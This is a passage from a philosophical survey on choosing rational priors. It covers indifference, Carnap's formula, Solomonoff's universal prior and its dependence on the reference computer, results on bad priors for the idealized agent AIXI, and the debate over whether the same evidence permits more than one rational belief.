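To apply the principle, though, Omar has to decide what counts as one possibility. Suppose the weighted coins come in two designs, one with a lead core and one with a bent rim, and both land heads 30% of the time. Omar could now count three possibilities and start out one third confident that the coin is fair. He could also count the two designs as a single possibility. The principle doesn't determine which count is correct.

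The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gives an example in which no way of counting looks better than the others. A factory makes cubes with edges up to 2 cm long, and you know nothing else about them. If you spread your confidence evenly over the possible lengths, the probability that the next cube has an edge of 1 cm or less is 1/2. But a cube with an edge of 1 cm or less has faces of 1 cm² or less, and faces can be as large as 4 cm², so spreading your confidence evenly over areas gives 1/4. Volumes go up to 8 cm³, so spreading it evenly over volumes gives 1/8.

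You could refuse to answer until you know how the factory chooses its sizes. That would be sensible, but it doesn't defend the principle, which is meant to guide agents who lack that kind of information.

### Carnap's formula

The same problem affects learning. Suppose an agent starts with no idea whether a new drug works, and then ten patients take it and all ten recover. How confident should she be that an eleventh will recover?

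She might begin by treating every sequence of outcomes as equally likely. Eleven patients can recover or fail to recover in 2,048 different orders. After ten recoveries, only two of these are left, one in which the eleventh patient recovers and one in which he doesn't. They are still equally likely, so she gives his recovery a probability of 1/2. She would give the next patient the same probability after a million recoveries, so an agent who is indifferent in this way never learns from experience.

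Alternatively, she might treat every *number* of recoveries as equally likely. There are twelve possible numbers, from zero to eleven, so each gets probability 1/12. Only one sequence has eleven recoveries, and it gets the whole 1/12. Eleven sequences have ten recoveries, and they split their 1/12 equally, so each gets 1/132. After ten recoveries in a row, the two remaining sequences have odds of 11 to 1, so her probability of an eleventh recovery is 11/12.

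Nearly everyone prefers the second answer because it lets the agent learn. But the principle of indifference supports both answers, so that reason comes from outside the principle.

Rudolf Carnap, who spent much of his career trying to build a logic of induction, showed in 1952 that the two answers belong to a single family. Suppose an agent has made n observations, each of which falls into one of k kinds, and n_i of them were of kind i. On Carnap's formula, her probability that the next one will be of kind i is

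(n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

λ works like a number of imaginary observations, divided evenly among the kinds. The larger λ is, the more real observations it takes to change her probabilities. For the drug, k is 2, and both n and n_i are 10.

| λ | Probability that the eleventh patient recovers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.955 |
| 2 | 0.917 (11/12) |
| 100 | 0.545 |
| infinite | 0.5 |

Lena, who treated every bias of a coin as equally likely, has λ = 2. Tom, who began with one imaginary head and ninety-nine imaginary tails, isn't in the family, because the formula requires an agent to start out neutral between the kinds. So Carnap's formula excludes some coherent priors, but it leaves open the choice of λ, which can make the difference between certainty and learning nothing.

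To choose the λ that works best, she would already have to know the recovery rate, which is what she wants to find out. If "best" means the smallest average squared error, Carnap showed that the best λ is (1 − S) / (S − 1/k), where S is the sum of the squares of the true long-run proportions. If 70% of patients recover in the long run, S is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58, and the best λ is 0.42 / 0.08 = 5.25. If 95% recover, it is about 0.23, and if exactly half do, it is infinite.

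Carnap had set out to find a logic of induction, and in 1950 he favored the value λ = k. By 1952 he was comparing the choice of λ to the choice of an instrument, which a person may replace if she is unhappy with how it works. In writings published after his death in 1970, he conceded that rational requirements narrow the choice without removing it, and he held that objectivists and subjectivists differ mainly in whether they emphasize the limits or the freedom.

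The formula also doesn't specify k, the number of kinds of outcome. If the doctors distinguish full from partial recovery, k is 3 instead of 2, and the prior probability that the first patient recovers at least partly rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

### Jeffreys, Jaynes and Pettigrew

The geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys concluded from the cube problem that a good rule must give the same answer however one describes the unknown quantity. His 1946 rule makes the prior density at each value proportional to the square root of the Fisher information at that value, which measures how well an observation would distinguish the value from nearby ones. Applying the rule to one description and then converting the result into another gives the same prior as applying the rule to the second description directly.

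For a coin of unknown bias, Jeffreys' rule yields the Beta(½, ½) prior, which is Carnap's formula with λ = 1. This offers the missing argument for a particular λ, but the prior depends on the experiment because the Fisher information does. Suppose an agent plans to toss a coin once, and it lands heads. Jeffreys' rule then leads her to a probability of 3/4 for heads on the next toss. If she had planned to keep tossing until the first head, the same result would have led her to 2/3. A statistician who wants a convention for reporting results can accept this. But an agent's opinion about a coin shouldn't depend on when she had planned to stop tossing it, as it would if the rule described her prior.

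The physicist E. T. Jaynes looked for transformations that leave an agent's problem unchanged and required her prior to stay the same under them. If she knows so little about a length that it makes no difference whether it is given in inches or centimeters, her prior must give equal probability to every doubling. Suppose the factory's cubes have edges between 0.5 cm and 2 cm. An edge is then as likely to be between 0.5 and 1 cm as between 1 and 2 cm, so the probability that it is shorter than 1 cm is 1/2. Face areas run from 0.25 to 4 cm² and volumes from 0.125 to 8 cm³, and 1 is halfway in doublings in both ranges, so she gets the same probability whether she describes the cubes by edge, area or volume.

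This works because the cubes now have a minimum size. In van Fraassen's version they don't, and there are infinitely many doublings between zero and 1 cm, so no probability distribution can give them all the same probability. The agent has to choose a minimum, and the probability of an edge below 1 cm depends on that choice. It is 77% with a minimum of 0.1 cm and 91% with a minimum of 0.001 cm.

Jaynes is better known for the rule of maximum entropy, under which an agent should choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what she knows. Entropy, −Σ p log p, measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Suppose she knows only that a die's average score is 4.5, where a fair die's would be 3.5. The rule gives the faces from one to six probabilities of about 5%, 8%, 11%, 17%, 24% and 35%. The premise is that she shouldn't commit herself to more than her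 information supports, and the rule is an attractive way to handle information of this kind. But a prior is meant to be her opinion before she has any information. With no constraints, the distribution with the highest entropy is the uniform one, so the rule becomes the principle of indifference again. If she applies it to sequences of patients, she will give the next patient a 1/2 chance of recovery however many earlier patients she has seen recover.

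Richard Pettigrew uses accuracy to argue for indifference. The accuracy argument for coherence gave no reason to prefer Ruth's prior, which scores 0.02 or 1.62 depending on the coin, or Omar's, which scores 0.50 either way (lower is better). Pettigrew adds the premise that an agent with no evidence should be as cautious as possible, and so should pick the prior whose worst score is least bad. Omar's worst score is 0.50, and any other division of confidence between the two hypotheses has a higher worst score.

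This is a real derivation, but it depends entirely on requiring caution. Ruth could reply that she is willing to risk a score of 1.62 for the chance of a 0.02, and it isn't obvious why that would be irrational. Pettigrew himself later allowed agents to differ in how much of this risk they take, and therefore in their priors. The result also depends on how the possibilities are listed. If the list distinguishes the two designs of weighted coin, the most cautious prior gives the fair coin 1/3.

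### The universal prior

Perhaps the correct prior should favor some hypotheses over others. Most people instinctively think the grue hypothesis is more complicated than its rival and so deserves less weight from the start. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to quantify that instinct.

Suppose an agent's observations are a string of 0s and 1s, and she wants to predict the next digit. Her hypotheses are computer programs that print such strings. She chooses a universal computer, meaning one that can imitate any other computer if it first gets the right instructions. A program L digits long gets a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra digit halves the weight. A 20-digit program gets about one in a million. The prior probability of a string is the sum of the weights of the programs whose output starts with it, leaving out any program that only adds digits to a shorter one that already counts. This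 is roughly the chance that the computer would print the string if someone wrote its program by tossing a fair coin.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, illustrates the idea with the string 0000000000. In an ordinary programming language, two short lines are enough to print zeros forever. A program that prints ten zeros and then switches to ones has to count them, so it is longer and gets less weight. The agent therefore expects another zero. One would hope that, in the same way, she expects the next emerald to be green.

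Defenders of the universal prior care more about another advantage, which is that it gives some weight to every hypothesis that a computer can calculate, including probabilistic ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents it as the completion of the Bayesian framework, on the ground that computable hypotheses cover essentially any natural environment we can conceive of. If the data come from some computable process, the agent's predictions will almost surely converge to the right ones.

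Some people doubt that the restriction to computable hypotheses is harmless. David Matolcsi repeats an old question of Wei Dai's in his post *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026). If an advanced and apparently honest alien civilization announced that it had a device for solving a problem that no computer can solve, should we be certain that the aliens are lying? An agent with the universal prior would have ruled out their claim before meeting them.

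Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, raises a different doubt, about whether simplicity explains any of this success. Convergence happens because the prior gives every computable hypothesis some positive weight. An agent who gave long programs more weight than many short ones would also converge, provided she left none out. The guarantee of eventual success therefore doesn't explain why it is rational to favor green over grue, since it also holds for priors that favor grue.

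### The constant in the invariance theorem

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Defenders of the universal prior answer this with the invariance theorem. Let K_U(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x on the universal computer U. For any two universal computers U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

This is because any program for V will run on U with a translator in front of it, and the translator has a fixed length however long the program is. So the weights that U and V give to their shortest programs for x differ by a factor of at most 2^c. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that the factor is at most 4^c once the weights are rescaled to add up to one, and warns that such factors may be very large.

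If c is 100, 2^c is about 10^30. Matolcsi's example shows why a number that large matters. A friend tells him that there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. Matolcsi would like to explain why this is wrong by appealing to a preference for simple hypotheses. On any normal computer, "the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door" takes a longer program than the laws of physics alone. But there is also a convoluted universal computer with Bigfoot-next-door built into its programming language, which makes the program very short, and his friend can say that he is using that one.

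The standard reply is that with enough evidence the two of them will come to agree. Matolcsi answers that he doesn't have unlimited evidence and wants to know whether to open the door. His position is somewhat worse than that. Suppose the Bigfoot hypothesis needs 100 extra digits on his computer and none on his friend's. He has seen far more than 100 digits' worth of evidence in his life, but none of it narrows the gap, because the Bigfoot hypothesis and its rival make the same predictions about everything except the next room. Every empty room he has looked into fits both, just as every emerald seen before 2050 fits both green and grue.

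Opening the door would refute the friend's hypothesis without necessarily refuting his choice of computer. His computer could use the start of each program to place Bigfoot behind one of a hundred doors. If a program begins with 1, the computer adds Bigfoot behind the first door and runs the rest of the program normally. If it begins with 01, Bigfoot is behind the second door, if it begins with 001, the third, and so on up to the hundredth. If it begins with a hundred 0s, the computer runs the rest with no Bigfoot. This computer is universal, and the translator it needs for ordinary programs is just those hundred 0s. The friend starts with a probability of 1/2 for the first door, 1/4 for the second and 1/8 for the third. Each time he finds a room empty, his probability for the next door rises to 1/2, even after ninety-nine empty rooms.

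The theory guarantees that the friend recovers after the hundredth door. Sterkenburg states the guarantee in terms of logarithmic loss, where a forecaster who gave probability p to what happened loses −log p. With logarithms to base 2, each false alarm at 50% adds one unit to the friend's loss. A translator of length c adds at most c units to his total loss, however long he lives. That is negligible over an infinite string of data, but a person with fewer than a hundred doors to open might be wrong every time.

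*All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects estimates of how large a constant between computers people would consider reasonable. Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of the field, expected a difference of hundreds of digits, not tens of thousands, which is good enough for measuring the complexity of *War and Peace*. His student Leonid Levin pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, as it does in the universal prior, so a tolerable constant would be in the tens. He designed a computer that he hoped would achieve this, but apparently nobody went on to use it. Bauwens and colleagues also make a rough comparison with early home computers, on which a program for translating a fairly complex language such as Pascal could sometimes fit into several kilobytes. That would put the constant between 10,000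 and 100,000.

It also matters whether we choose the computers or the string first. The invariance theorem covers the case where we fix two computers and then let the string grow. Sterkenburg explains that the difference in complexity *per digit* then shrinks to nothing. In the dispute about Bigfoot, however, the string is fixed first and is all the data an agent has, so we can find two computers that assign it complexities differing by as much as we like.

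### Priors that do lasting harm

The friend's false alarms stop, but when an agent's choices affect what she observes, a bad universal prior can mislead her forever.

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no invariance theorem holds for AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI starts with a universal prior over environments and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

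Their main example is the "dogmatic prior". For any policy that a computer could follow, however silly, there is an environment that behaves like the ordinary world while the agent follows the policy, but gives her zero reward forever if she departs from it even once. This environment is computable, so every universal prior must give it some weight, and a prior defined using a suitably chosen computer gives it nearly all the weight. Suppose the ordinary universal prior keeps 1% of the weight. If the agent disobeys, she expects an average reward below 0.01, because she is almost certain of punishment. If she obeys, she expects the reward that the ordinary prior predicts for following the policy, so she obeys unless that reward is also close to zero.

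She never finds out that the threat is empty. While she obeys, the punishing environment and the ordinary one predict the same observations, so no observation shifts her confidence from one to the other. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent earns 1 for each digit she predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third digit right. She follows it forever and averages 1/3, while random guessing would average 1/2.

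The constant in this example is small in one direction, because on the dogmatic computer the translator for ordinary programs needs only about seven digits. The merging of opinions doesn't correct her mistake either, because her predictions become accurate only for the results of her own actions, and her mistake is about what would have happened if she had acted differently.

A second example, the indifference prior, concerns an agent who cares only about a fixed number of steps. Leike and Hutter construct a universal computer on which her observations during those steps don't depend on her actions. Every policy, including doing nothing, is then optimal under her prior. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a prior that stops a computable variant of AIXI from acting at all.

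One remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes the problem this way, and mentions a method in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent who explores enough will eventually test the threat. But Leike and Hutter point out that exploring can require actions that the agent believes are very likely to be disastrous. Some threats are real, so an agent who tests them all may do worse than one with a timid prior. How much she chooses to explore also depends on how dangerous she thinks the world is, and that opinion comes from her prior.

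Leike and Hutter think the dogmatic computer is an unnatural one. They report that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define natural computers by how easily they imitate one another. He considered moving at random from computer to computer, with a move more likely when the translator between them is shorter. Each computer's weight would have been the long-run share of time spent there, but the calculation has no stable solution. One could instead require the translators between a candidate and some reference computer to be short, but then somebody has to choose the reference computer.

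Averaging over all the universal computers does not avoid the choice of a prior, because the average needs weights, and different weights can give different priors. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) studies such averages for a different purpose, as a model of learning from a collection of data. It proves that each way of weighting the computers gives the universal prior of some single computer, and that every universal prior, including the friend's, is such an average.

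### Neth's dilemma

A second problem with the universal prior is that nobody can calculate it. Adding up the weights requires knowing which programs will eventually print the string, and no general procedure can determine this. The usual reply is that one can approximate the prior, for instance by running the programs for a limited time and ignoring those that haven't finished.

Defenders justify the choice of computer by saying that all universal priors converge, and they respond to the uncomputability by saying that we can use approximations. Neth objects that the second reply undermines the first, because the approximations don't all converge.

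His argument relies on a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963 as a criticism of Carnap. Suppose a computer can calculate an agent's prior, and we always show her the digit she considers less likely to come next, or 0 if she considers them equally likely. She never gives the digit she is about to see a probability above 1/2. A program can generate the whole sequence by calculating her probabilities and applying this rule. So the sequence has a computable pattern, but she will never detect it, and her prior gives it a probability of zero.

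Such a pattern can be very simple, as in the case of Carnap's formula with λ = 2. The agent first gives each digit a probability of 1/2, so we show her 0. She now gives 0 a probability of 2/3, so we show her 1, which brings her back to 1/2. If we continue, she sees 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on forever. An agent who follows Carnap's formula can't learn this pattern, because she considers only how many times each digit has appeared.

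More sophisticated agents have more complicated blind spots, but every computable prior has one. Two approximations to the universal prior can have different blind spots and so disagree about what is possible, but the theorem that opinions merge requires them to agree about this. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one prior leaves open something that a second excludes, the first must give some probability to the two moving toward *maximal* disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. Requiring all acceptable approximations to have the same blind spots would add an assumption about the world, and the universal prior appealed to people because it assumes nothing about the world beyond computability.

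A defender might say that her real prior is the uncomputable one and that she uses approximations only to estimate it. Neth admits that this would escape the dilemma, but he doubts that a physical agent can have such a prior, since anything the agent could represent and act on seems to be computable. His doubt depends on what it takes to have a prior, which he doesn't try to settle.

Sterkenburg is more critical of approximation. Any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to the universal prior relative to some universal computer and time limit, so Carnap's formula is already one. An agent trying to approximate the universal prior therefore has almost no guidance until someone specifies the computer, and Sterkenburg suspects that arguments for a particular computer will turn out to be arguments for particular assumptions about the world.

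### Whether there is a fact to find

Recent work mostly responds by claiming less for the universal prior. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree by convention on one simple reference computer, which people could expect one another to choose. Each person could keep using her preferred language, with its translator counted separately, and the constants would stay small. The convention would help people compare results, but Matolcsi's friend hasn't adopted it, and that doesn't show that he is wrong about the next room.

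*Realism about the external world* (2026) counts only predictions that hold for every universal computer. This removes the arbitrary choice of computer, but it also means giving up the search for the correct prior. The long-run theorems still hold. The rule excludes the probability that Bigfoot is next door, because that probability varies from one computer to another.

The failure of all these rules shows little about whether there is one correct prior, since people often fail to find things that exist. The disagreement among the rules is more informative. In the 1930s several logicians independently tried to define what makes a procedure computable, and their very different definitions turned out to pick out the same functions. Many people took this as a sign that there had been something to define. The rules for priors show no such agreement. After ten recoveries in ten, they give 1/2,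 11/12 or 0.955, depending on the rule and how the patients are described. This counts somewhat against a unique correct prior, though a realist can say that most of the rules are wrong.

The rules also fail for the same reason. Each one derives a prior from an input, whether a list of possibilities, a value of λ, an experiment, an attitude to risk or a computer, but none of them determines which input is correct. If there is a correct input, mathematical form alone can't settle what it is, since the Bigfoot computer is mathematically as universal as any other. A realist could accept this and hold that some descriptions of the world really are better than others, so that an agent who sorts emeralds by "grue" has made a mistake even before she sees one. The results of Leike and Hutter and of Neth don't refute that view, but the realist still has to explain how anyone could know which descriptions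 are the good ones.

The obvious evidence for a correct prior is our confidence that the Bigfoot computer is a bad choice, but that confidence is hard to interpret. Matolcsi has looked into many rooms and knows something about which animals live where, so his sense that 50% is absurd comes partly from evidence. That evidence counts against Bigfoot only if one already expects unseen rooms to resemble seen ones. Nearly all people do expect this, which could be because it is a fact about rationality that they can all recognize, or because evolution or upbringing gave them similar priors.

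Putnam's result, by contrast, is an impossibility proof. It shows that no computable prior can detect every computable pattern, so if the correct prior must do this, no computable prior is correct. A realist has two coherent responses. She can say that the correct prior is an ideal that no physical agent can meet, much as a person might fall short of perfect consistency through no fault of her own. Or she can say that agents ought to have only priors that they can have, in which case the correct prior will miss some computable patterns, and someone must say which ones it should miss.

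A weaker form of realism avoids much of this difficulty. We can say that Matolcsi's friend is mistaken without knowing what number he should have given, or even believing that there was exactly one correct number. One in a million and one in a billion might both be reasonable answers, while 50% is not.

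## Whether the same evidence can support more than one rational belief

*Permission to Believe* (Schoenfield 2014) defines Uniqueness as the thesis that, for any body of evidence and any proposition, there is only one attitude that a person with that evidence can rationally take to the proposition. The attitude might be belief, suspension of judgment or a degree of confidence such as 78%. Permissivism is the denial of Uniqueness, so a single case in which the same evidence allows more than one rational attitude would be enough to prove it. Someone who thinks that, on the same evidence, one in a million and one in a billion are both reasonable probabilities for Bigfoot's existence, but 50% is not, is a permissivist.

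Greco and Hedden's *Uniqueness and Metaepistemology* describes a paleontologist, Phil, who thinks that an asteroid was a major cause of the dinosaurs' extinction but that volcanic eruptions also played a significant part. Suppose his colleague Maya has exactly the same evidence but favors the theory that the asteroid acted alone, and both have ruled out every other theory. They agree that the evidence is three times as probable on the mixed theory as on the asteroid theory. Before seeing it, Phil thought the two theories equally likely, while Maya, who gives more weight to simplicity, favored the asteroid theory by 9 to 1. Phil's odds on the mixed theory are now 3 to 1 and Maya's are 3 to 9, so he is 75% confident in it and she is 25% confident.

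If Uniqueness is true, at least one of them has responded to the file irrationally. Uniqueness also implies that there is exactly one rational prior, because it applies even to someone with no evidence. Nobody has ever been without evidence, but we can get the same result by working backward. If 75% is the only rational response to the file, and the file triples the odds, then the only rational prior was even odds.

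That one prior might not assign a single number to each proposition. Greco and Hedden mention the view that when considerations such as simplicity and explanatory power conflict, the rational response is a range of probabilities, perhaps everything from 25% to 75%. Phil and Maya would then both be wrong, because both are too definite.

"Rational" has to mean more than "coherent" in this debate. Phil and Maya are both coherent, so Uniqueness would be obviously false if coherence were the only requirement. Greco and Hedden take the question to be which attitudes are *reasonable*, meaning that they fit the reasons a person has. Someone who sees a forecast of heavy rain and confidently expects sunshine may be coherent without being reasonable.

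A permissivist can hold that Phil and Maya are both rational even if Phil's way of weighing evidence allows only 75% and Maya's allows only 25%. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, observe that many permissivists think rational people can differ on the same evidence, but that each person can rationally hold only one view on it. Several arguments for Uniqueness are much stronger against permissivists who think one person could rationally hold either of two views.

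### Why people think Phil and Maya could both be rational

The philosopher Gideon Rosen wrote in 2001 that it should be obvious that reasonable people can disagree about a single body of evidence. He gave divided juries and paleontologists as examples. Alvin Goldman pointed out that people rarely share all their evidence. Two jurors hear the same testimony, but one may have spent years around habitual liars, and that experience is also evidence about whether the witness is honest.

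Schoenfield accepts that some disagreements are like this but doubts that the paleontologists' disagreement is, since they can all read nearly everything relevant to it in books and papers. Moreover, we trust a paleontologist over a philosopher about dinosaurs because she has more of the relevant evidence. If we stretched the notion of relevant evidence so that even knowing the layout of grocery stores in Ohio could count, we could no longer be sure that she has more of it.

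A defender of Uniqueness can say instead that Phil or Maya has made a small mistake. Real people are never perfectly rational, and as Greco and Hedden note, falling short of the ideal doesn't make someone as irrational as a conspiracy theorist. This is a good reply to Rosen, because his examples show only that sensible people disagree, which both sides accept.

A better argument for permissivism is that Uniqueness requires rationality to be very precise. Schoenfield asks whether your evidence determines exactly how confident you should be that there are more than three hundred elephants. She also asks how many black ravens a person must see before it becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black. Defenders of Uniqueness have to say that there is an exact number, such as 28. General principles about favoring hypotheses that are simple or explain a lot don't seem able to produce that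 number, and the formal rules for choosing a prior have produced several incompatible answers. Schoenfield concludes that Uniqueness requires a great many facts about rationality that nothing explains.

But most permissivists also need facts of this kind. If any confidence between 25% and 75% is a rational response to the file, something has to make 76% irrational. Dogramaci and Horowitz say that the limits of a permitted range may be even harder to know than a single permitted number. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* similarly argues that permissivists have relied on examples and can't explain why some cases are permissive or how permissive they are.

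A permissivist might answer that the limits are vague. Greco and Hedden let the defender of Uniqueness say something similar, that there is one rational response but it is indeterminate which. So the demand for an explanation doesn't favor either side much. Extreme permissivists have the least trouble with it, because they accept every coherent prior and so have no further limits to explain, but they have to count the believer in grue as rational.

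### White's pills

In 2005 Roger White argued that permissivists can't explain why anyone should bother to reason. As Schoenfield presents it, his argument concerns evidence that permits either belief or disbelief.

1. Suppose that your evidence makes it rational to believe some proposition and also rational to disbelieve it, and that you know this.
2. If the two responses are equally rational, then you should think that forming a view by examining the evidence is no more likely to lead you to the truth than picking one of the two at random.
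3. You could pick at random by taking one of two pills, one of which would make you believe the proposition and the other disbelieve it.
4. So you should think that a random pill is as good a way of finding the truth as examining the evidence.
5. But examining the evidence is clearly better, so no evidence is like that.

Schoenfield rejects the second step. In her view, what someone can rationally believe depends on their epistemic standards as well as their evidence. A person's standards are a function that assigns an attitude to each body of evidence, and the person expects this function to lead them toward truths and away from falsehoods. For a Bayesian, the standards are the person's prior, including their conditional probabilities. Several sets of standards are rational, but nobody regards all of them as equally likely to lead to the truth.

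Phil would refuse the pill because he expects it to make his belief less accurate. Suppose it would leave him either 75% or 25% confident in the mixed theory, depending on a coin toss. On the squared-error measure of inaccuracy, 75% scores 0.125 if the theory is true and 1.125 if it is false, and these scores are reversed at 25%. Since Phil is now 75% confident, he expects a score of 0.375 at 75% and 0.875 at 25%. His expected score with the pill is the average, 0.625, which is worse than the 0.375 he expects without it. Maya would refuse it too, because by her calculation 25% is the better level of confidence.

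A pill that also changed Phil's standards would be no more attractive to him. He knows he would be satisfied with the result afterward, but when he decides whether to take the pill, he expects the new standards to do worse than his current ones.

White could ask why Phil trusts his own standards more than Maya's, given that he thinks hers are just as rational. Schoenfield admits that Phil has no reason independent of his own standards. But she thinks a defender of Uniqueness is in the same position. If Phil believed that his standards were the only rational ones, he would still have to use them to show it, as anyone would when justifying their most basic way of weighing evidence.

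This seems right. It shows that a permissivist can prefer reasoning to pills, which White denied. But it gives no reason to start with Phil's prior rather than Maya's, because Maya can say exactly the same things in favor of hers.

### Learning where one's standards came from

Suppose Phil discovers that he weighs evidence as he does only because of where he studied, and that he would have ended up at 25% if he had gone to Maya's university. Should this make him less confident? Schoenfield compares cases like this to one in which a student solves a logic problem and then learns that her teacher tossed a coin to decide whether to drug her coffee. People who take the drug nearly always get such problems wrong, so the student should clearly become less confident in her answer.

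There are two possible explanations of why the student should. If she sets her own reasoning aside, there is a significant chance that her answer is irrational, and also a significant chance that it is false. But Phil's discovery gives him no reason to think he is irrational, since either university would have given him rational standards.

The second explanation would require Phil to lower his confidence whether or not he had learned about his education. Once he sets his own reasoning aside, he knows only that rational people with the file can reach either conclusion, so there is always a significant chance that his view is false. Requiring people to give up their views in every permissive case amounts to denying that there are permissive cases. Schoenfield concludes that a permissivist should accept only the first explanation, and that Phil can stay at 75%.

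Schoenfield's main example is a person who learns that she believes in God only because of the community she grew up in. Anyone who thinks this is a good reason for doubt, even when the person's reasoning was faultless, can reverse Schoenfield's argument and use it against Permissivism.

### Gaining truth and avoiding error

Thomas Kelly thinks that White's arguments apply only to permissivists who let one person choose among several views. He also suggests that people may differ because they give different weight to the two goals of rational belief that William James identified, believing truths and avoiding errors. Horowitz explains in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* that these goals conflict, since a person could achieve the first by believing everything and the second by believing nothing. People can favor either goal to different degrees. If several ways of balancing them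 are rational, several responses to the same evidence might be too.

Suppose that someone gains one point for a true belief, loses points for a false one, and gets nothing for suspending judgment. If she loses one point for an error, she should believe whatever she considers more than 50% likely. If she loses four points, she should believe only what she considers more than 80% likely. Two people who are both 75% confident in the mixed theory could therefore rationally differ, with one believing it and the other suspending judgment.

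This is an attractive account of differences in outright belief, but it doesn't explain how Phil and Maya could rationally have different priors, because the two people it describes have the same degree of confidence. Horowitz also disputes that different ways of balancing the two goals support different rational responses to the same evidence.

In *Impermissive Bayesianism*, Christopher Meacham considers priors directly and rejects four of White's arguments against Permissivism, along with White's defense of the principle of indifference. White worries that a permissivist could flip back and forth between two rational views. A permissive Bayesian can reply that people may start with different priors, but conditionalization lets them change their probabilities only when they learn something. Phil could have been rational with Maya's prior, but if he has learned nothing new, he has to stay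 at 75%.

### Horowitz on the value of rationality

Horowitz (2013), in *Immoderately rational*, imagines a pamphlet offering a birthday present for your little brother. Technicians will gently scramble his brain to make him epistemically rational, and he will keep all the evidence he already has. This sounds like a good present because he often reasons badly, and Horowitz challenges permissivists to explain why it would be one.

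A defender of Uniqueness can make the natural appeal to accuracy. If 75% is the only rational response to the file, a rational person who wants her brother's beliefs to be accurate will want him to be 75% confident. An extreme permissivist can't say that rational people will recommend their own views to everyone as the only rational ones. He can still say that each coherent person expects her own probabilities to be more accurate than any alternative, though an incoherent person may not.

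Moderate permissivists have more trouble. Suppose they count any confidence from 25% to 75% as rational, and Phil, who is 75% confident, is buying the present. On the squared-error measure, he expects 80% to score only 0.005 worse than his own 75%, and 25% to score 0.5 worse. So he would much rather his brother ended up at 80%, which is irrational, than at 25%, which is rational. If accuracy is what makes rationality valuable, it is hard to see why it should matter to Phil that 75% is rational and 80% is not.

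Defenders of Uniqueness face a version of the same difficulty. Suppose that 75% is the only rational response and Maya, at 25%, has unknowingly made a mistake. She would expect moving to 75% to make her beliefs less accurate. The value of being rational is plain only to people who are already rational.

*Permissivism and the Truth-Connection* tries to show that rationality can be both permissive and valuable as a guide to truth. It distinguishes fine-grained from coarse-grained descriptions of how a person forms beliefs. "Start at even odds and conditionalize" is fine-grained, and Phil can compare methods of this kind by their expected accuracy. "Respond rationally" is coarse-grained, since Phil and Maya both do it. The paper argues that we should instead compare coarse-grained methods by asking whether one is sure to be more accurate than another. That question is easier for permissivists,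 because they don't have to rank everyone's beliefs from Phil's point of view to answer it. But the test is too weak to explain why 80% lies outside the rational range, since neither 80% nor 25% is sure to be more accurate than the other.

### Pettigrew on epistemic risk

In *What Is the Value of Rationality?*, Pettigrew (2022) thinks that philosophers who derive rational requirements from accuracy are particularly well placed to answer Horowitz. His answer relies on the idea that people can rationally differ in how much epistemic risk they take, meaning how willing they are to risk being badly wrong for a chance of being very nearly right.

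A simple rule proposed by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, which Pettigrew generalizes, shows how such attitudes can determine a prior. The agent considers only the best and worst scores that each option could give her, and decides how much weight to put on each. Ruth's prior of 90%, for example, scores 0.02 at best and 1.62 at worst. If she puts 90% of the weight on the best case, her prior's weighted score is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18, and no prior does better. With the same weights, Omar's prior of 50% gets 0.50 and complete certainty gets 0.20. If Omar puts at least half of the weight on the worst case, his own prior has the best weighted score.

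On this account, Ruth and Omar can both be rational. The benefit of being rational is having the prior that best serves the goal of accuracy, given how much risk you are willing to take. Making your brother rational would benefit him by giving him beliefs that suit his own attitude to risk, even if you expected other beliefs to be more accurate.

The rule also gives Ruth more freedom than she may have wanted, because it scores a prior of 10% exactly as well as one of 90%. The two priors have the same best and worst scores, but in opposite outcomes. So even with a single attitude to risk, Ruth has two options and can only choose between them arbitrarily. White's pill is no longer absurd here, because Ruth has no evidence to examine yet and could just as well toss a coin. Once she has picked, she will expect her own prior to be the more accurate one and will refuse to switch.

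A more serious problem is that, with two hypotheses, the account makes every coherent prior best for someone with some attitude to risk. A person who puts 99.99% of the weight on the best case may begin 99.99% confident that the coin is fair. If every attitude to risk is rational, then so is every prior in this example, and we are back to extreme Permissivism. We can avoid that only if some attitudes to epistemic risk are irrational, and the limits on rational risk-taking would then need the same sort of explanation as the limits on rational priors.

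### Deference

Other arguments for Uniqueness start from what people use the word "rational" for. Greco and Hedden suggest that one of its main uses is to mark people whose opinions we should adopt. They propose that if you judge someone's belief to be rational, and you have no relevant evidence that they lack, you should defer to them by adopting that belief yourself.

Suppose Kim, a student who hasn't seen the file, knows that Phil is 75% confident in the mixed theory and Maya is 25% confident in it. If Kim thinks both of them are rational, it seems she should adopt both levels of confidence, which is impossible. A permissivist might say that Phil and Maya ought to move closer together once they learn about each other. Greco and Hedden count this as a concession, because anyone who knew about the disagreement would then have only one rational response. But they acknowledge that it falls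 short of Uniqueness, because two people who didn't know about their disagreement could still rationally differ.

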